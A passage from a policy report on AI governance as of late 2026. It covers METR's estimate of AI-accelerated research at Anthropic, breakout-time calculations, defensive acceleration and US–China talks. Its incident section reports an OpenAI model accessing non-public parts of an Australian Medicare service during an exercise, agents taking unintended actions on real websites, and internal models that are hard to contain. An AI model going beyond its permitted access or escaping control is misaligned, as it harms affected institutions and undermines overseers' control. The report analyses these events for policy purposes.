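These rates describe research that people mostly did themselves. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff of the independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the ECI to compare how quickly its models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About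 Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The data mostly concern tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check why METR credits AI.

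A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started by a pseudonymous writer in 2024, suggests another cause. The best score on the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The comment points out that this was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same technique. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed at first, but thinks AI is the main one now. The cause matters because one new technique speeds up progress once, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep speeding it up.

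If METR is right, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that overall progress comes from training compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year (an invented figure) and efficiency sixfold, their product grows 24-fold. Twice that pace is 24 × 24, or 576-fold a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to improve 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times its previous pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

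These gains could greatly shorten breakout time. In the earlier example, a country with 10,000 hidden H100s needed 117 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Getting access, deciding what to do and stopping the project took about 46 days, which left inspectors roughly 70 days to detect it. With sixfold gains a year, breakout time falls to 46 days after about six months, so inspectors would have to detect the project on its first day. With 144-fold gains a year, it falls to 46 days in a little over two months.

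The calculation assumes that the secret project has the newest methods and that they work equally well at its scale. Neither is certain, and a halt that restricted both research and large experiments would slow the decline. Even so, METR's finding weakens any strategy that needs a long time to respond, including threats of sabotage and a halt with a fixed compute limit. It also strengthens the argument for agreeing on a response in advance.

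Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers, using a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Research output in this model grows with the square root of each, so tripling output through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess for Anthropic to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times. If a small group could do the work of a much larger one, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

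Governments might notice the acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rival government without access to Anthropic's data would find it even harder to judge whether they had.

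### Can defence keep pace?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in 2023. Its supporters want to develop protective technology faster than the means of attack and make it widely available, instead of relying on central control of AI. The lag of open-weight models behind the leading models on hacking tests gives a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. AISI found that this lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

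Safeguards add little to that time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with a leading closed model, but would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

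Defenders have some advantages that these tests leave out. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools. The simulated networks also had no active defenders or security software, so a model that did well there might fail against a well-protected company. However, in April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and the measured lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

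Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox browser fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In such cases defenders have only days to install a fix after it is published. Uren (2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated.

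A few months of preparation help only if defenders fix flaws and install the fixes within that time. The hacking tests measure how much time defenders have, but not how well they use it, so they cannot show whether defensive acceleration works. AISI's figures do weaken the case for a light-touch approach, because defenders had less time in 2026 than in 2025. Barry's later estimate of 6–7 months is a little more reassuring, though it comes from a different index.

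Success in cybersecurity may not carry over to biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and distribution took much longer. A preparation time of 4 to 7 months would be too short to develop and authorise a vaccine at that speed.

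A single failure can also do more harm in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. Companies can usually restore data from a backup, so society can tolerate some successful cyberattacks, but one successful release of a contagious virus could cause a catastrophe. If defences stopped 99 per cent of attempts, there would still be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed.

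Unlike hackers, biological attackers need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and a failed experiment may take weeks to repeat. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, and better ventilation or masks would protect people even from an unidentified virus. These defences can be deployed before a vaccine exists, so a government that wanted to rely on defensive acceleration would need them in place before open-weight models could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

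## What governments, companies and the public have done since 2025

Every scenario depends on a guess about politics, and the events of 2026 give a first check on these guesses. A coordinated halt requires the US and Chinese governments to accept limits. A US national project requires the American government to take control of AI development, while light-touch development requires it to intervene little. Threats of sabotage depend on leaders seeing a rival's AI project as dangerous enough to attack.

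### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should also hold talks on AI in general, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

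Officials first met for these talks in September, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led them, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. China's commerce ministry confirmed the meeting, but its remarks in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) gave no details of the AI discussion. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

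Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two presidents agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the dialogue need not concern systems that far surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still referred to "artificial intelligence".

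The governments' accounts also differ on more important points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November | The same |
| Incident channel | Either side can quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Not on the public list of topics |
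| Military AI | Humans take part in all major military decisions | AI in general stays under human control |

The last row concerns the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and human control, but it does not mention military AI. The evidence for a military agreement is therefore one American official's description of it.

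Even that description leaves unclear which decisions need human involvement and what counts as involvement. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "major" ones, and the narrower wording might not cover a drone that picks its own targets. An officer with only two seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

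The incident channel has similar gaps. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff it or what should follow an alert. It also summarises an argument by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced the same problem and wanted a line to Beijing set up in advance, which now exists on paper.

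The November exchange is hard to trace. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Reuters nor Xinhua reported a separate session in their coverage of the meeting.

None of these agreements limits the size of training runs, restricts research or allows inspections. They most closely resemble the first steps in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Governments that intended to keep racing might take those steps too, because a hotline helps rivals avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 and continued to build missiles.

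The channel is weak evidence that both governments would eventually accept a verified halt, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer puts the chance of that at 10 per cent, and thinks governments open to a halt would set up such a channel 90 per cent of the time and governments set on racing 70 per cent of the time. News of the channel should then raise the observer's estimate from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Now suppose governments open to a halt would let foreign inspectors into a major data centre 30 per cent of the time, and governments set on racing 2 per cent of the time. Seeing that happen should raise the estimate from 10 to 62.5 per cent. Whatever the exact percentages, it is hard to dispute that admitting inspectors is stronger evidence than setting up a channel.

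Other statements point away from a halt. Presidents Trump and Xi both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow development, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (Al Jazeera staff, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

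Xi's language is warmer. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could compete over AI but "may cooperate even more", and that they should jointly prevent its misuse. China gave up nothing by saying this, but loss of control and misuse are two of Barnett and Scher's four dangers, so the Chinese government is at least familiar with the subject of a halt.

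### Rivalry alongside the talks

On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

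China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

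By May 2026 the United States had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Then, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

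Smuggling continues to weaken these rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were probably reaching China illegally, PBS News reported. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect American curbs to speed up that effort. If they are right, the United States will gradually lose bargaining power and the sales records that inspectors would use to count Chinese hardware.

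All this is good evidence of a commercial and military contest, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. If the Chinese government thought a model could soon give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it would have little reason to exempt open-source technology from export controls or let foreigners use restricted models online. The draft therefore gives some support to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, although a secret state project would not appear in a list of export rules.

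Some competitive measures would also help enforce a halt. To stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, a government must require data centres to identify their customers. An inspector looking for banned training would need the same information.

### Has the light-touch approach lasted?

Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in once private AI systems can help design weapons. The Trump administration has become more involved, though so far by asking companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

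Deadlines were added to the accord on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

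An audit could still matter if it gave outsiders access to unreleased models and a bad result had consequences. But companies have only promised to meet the deadline, and missing it would not break the law. The arrangement is closer to industry self-regulation with a powerful sponsor than to the licensing of medicines or aircraft.

In a national project, the government would own frontier developers, direct their research or merge them into one programme, and it has done none of these. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is part of the usual argument for a national project, but the laboratories are still private and compete with one another. Al Jazeera also reported that American lawmakers had proposed sweeping AI restrictions, including a ban on superintelligence, though a proposal is weak evidence of what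 Congress will pass.

The light-touch approach remains in place, with more supervision than in 2025. This does not refute Barnett and Scher's prediction that it will end, because they gave no date. The prediction would be easier to test if they specified a date and the capability they expect to make governments take over.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Google and Meta, which joined the American accord, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

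Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The United States had already told the G20, the group of large economies, that it should not govern AI. Guterres can convene governments, but he cannot make the United States or China accept oversight. The Paris signatories may still manage to agree on shared tests and incident reports without them. Limits on frontier training would be harder to agree, because most of it takes place in the two countries that stayed out.

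### Were the incidents warning shots?

In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was taking part in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government had begun planning tougher rules. There is no public record of any steps beyond planning.

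Companies reacted faster than governments. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that, during tests and internal use, its model Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although testers learn less about how an agent behaves online without it.

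Wider fears of catastrophe probably did more than the breach to bring about the US–China incident channel. The two governments announced the channel in the month when Australia found out about the breach, but Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk about AI in May, before the breach happened. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says these fears put AI at the top of the September agenda.

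The Medicare breach was at most a small warning shot. It changed some company practices and one middle power's plans, but neither the United States nor China accepted a limit because of it. An incident that does little harm can even reassure officials, who may conclude that such failures are easy to survive.

The delay in reporting this breach is more worrying than the damage it did. In the earlier example of a country with 10,000 hidden chips, inspectors had about 70 days to detect a dangerous training run. The victim of this breach heard of it only after roughly three months, even though the developer was a company in a friendly country with no reason to start a war. Washington and Beijing cannot use a channel between them to warn each other of an incident that a company has not yet reported to its own government. An effective system would need to legally require companies to report incidents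 within hours or days.

Warnings can also come from inside the companies without any public incident. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back.

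Employees know things about these systems that outsiders don't, so their fears deserve more weight than the general public's. But "many" is vague, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. A stronger test would be an anonymous survey of all technical staff at both companies, with separate questions about release, internal use and further training.

The report also shows a weakness in rules that apply only when a company releases a model. A system that escapes control during training can do harm before any customer uses it, and the Medicare breach happened during an internal exercise. Anthropic likewise said in its response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies keep their best models to themselves, governments and rivals will also know less about what those models can do.

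### What the surveys measure

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States. The comparison below also includes a survey of researchers and a survey that covers China, both older than the 2026 American polls.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Americans | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
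| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Development of superhuman AI | 64% want none until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever |
| Ipsos | 2024 | Adults in 32 countries | Whether AI products do more good than harm | 83% agree in China, 39% in the US |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median answer of 5% |

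AP-NORC found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so the issue does not yet divide voters along party lines. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each, so the result is unlikely to come from one badly worded question.

Poll figures can combine people with quite different views. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes both people who are "very" concerned and people who are "somewhat" concerned, and the second group may never think about the subject again. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, combined people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it, although the two groups would want very different treaties.

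Even experts' risk estimates are sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. A different group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The answers are evidence that many of the researchers take the danger seriously, but not that the true risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

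The Chinese result is limited evidence of opposition to a halt, although people who like a technology may not want to stop it. Ipsos asked about products and services, which a halt could leave on sale, and people who like these can still fear a system that nobody can switch off. Its Chinese respondents are also more urban and educated than the population. Public opinion influences policy less directly in China than in the United States, so we would learn more from a survey of Chinese officials, though honest answers might be hard to obtain.

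The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls do not show whether Americans who are worried about extinction would support a treaty. The pollsters asked about speed and fear, not whether people would accept foreign inspectors, slower medical research or the risk that China cheats. As an invented example, suppose half of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent would support a treaty with inspections, and half of those would still support it after hearing that it might delay new medicines. Support would then be only about 18 per cent.

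Public support for a policy can make it easier for a leader to act, but it doesn't force the leader to do so. During the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, polls regularly found that around 70 per cent of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and still won 49 states in the 1984 election, because many people who favoured it cared more about other things. Public pressure may still have helped bring about the treaty he signed in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

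Pollsters could measure support for a treaty better by asking randomly assigned groups different versions of the same question. One group would hear only that a treaty would limit dangerous AI. Others would also hear about its drawbacks, or about a 20 per cent chance that another country would cheat. The drop in support between groups would show how firm that support is. It would also help to ask people to rank AI against inflation, health care and immigration, because the senators who must ratify a treaty will make the same comparison.

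### The four scenarios in December 2026

The present looks most like the light-touch scenario, with parts of two others.

| Scenario | What is present | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | A US–China dialogue, an incident channel, and shared language about human control | Limits on training or research, inspections, and an agreed way to stop |
| US national project | Chip controls, and an official aim of staying ahead of China | Government ownership or direction of frontier development |
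| Light-touch | Private companies that run frontier development under voluntary commitments | Proof that companies will hold back when it is costly, or that defences keep pace |
| Threat of sabotage | Mutual suspicion, and American complaints about Chinese cyberattacks and copying | Publicly declared red lines, or threats to disable a rival's AI project |

The evidence that no state has threatened sabotage is the least complete, because states would make some threats in private and carry out the first attacks in secret. Still, if either government believed in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, it would want its rival to know its red line, and neither has publicly stated one.

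This report lists chip controls under the national project because Barnett and Scher describe them as its first step. They could equally be an early part of an off switch, or trade policy. How the American government uses the information it collects will eventually show which explanation is right. Sharing it with Chinese inspectors would suggest a halt, while using it to reserve chips for a state programme would suggest a national project.

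Two clearer tests come in December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, where they could agree on what counts as a reportable incident or name the people who will staff the channel. The six American companies must have auditors in place by 31 December. If one fails an audit, the government will have to decide whether a voluntary accord is enough.
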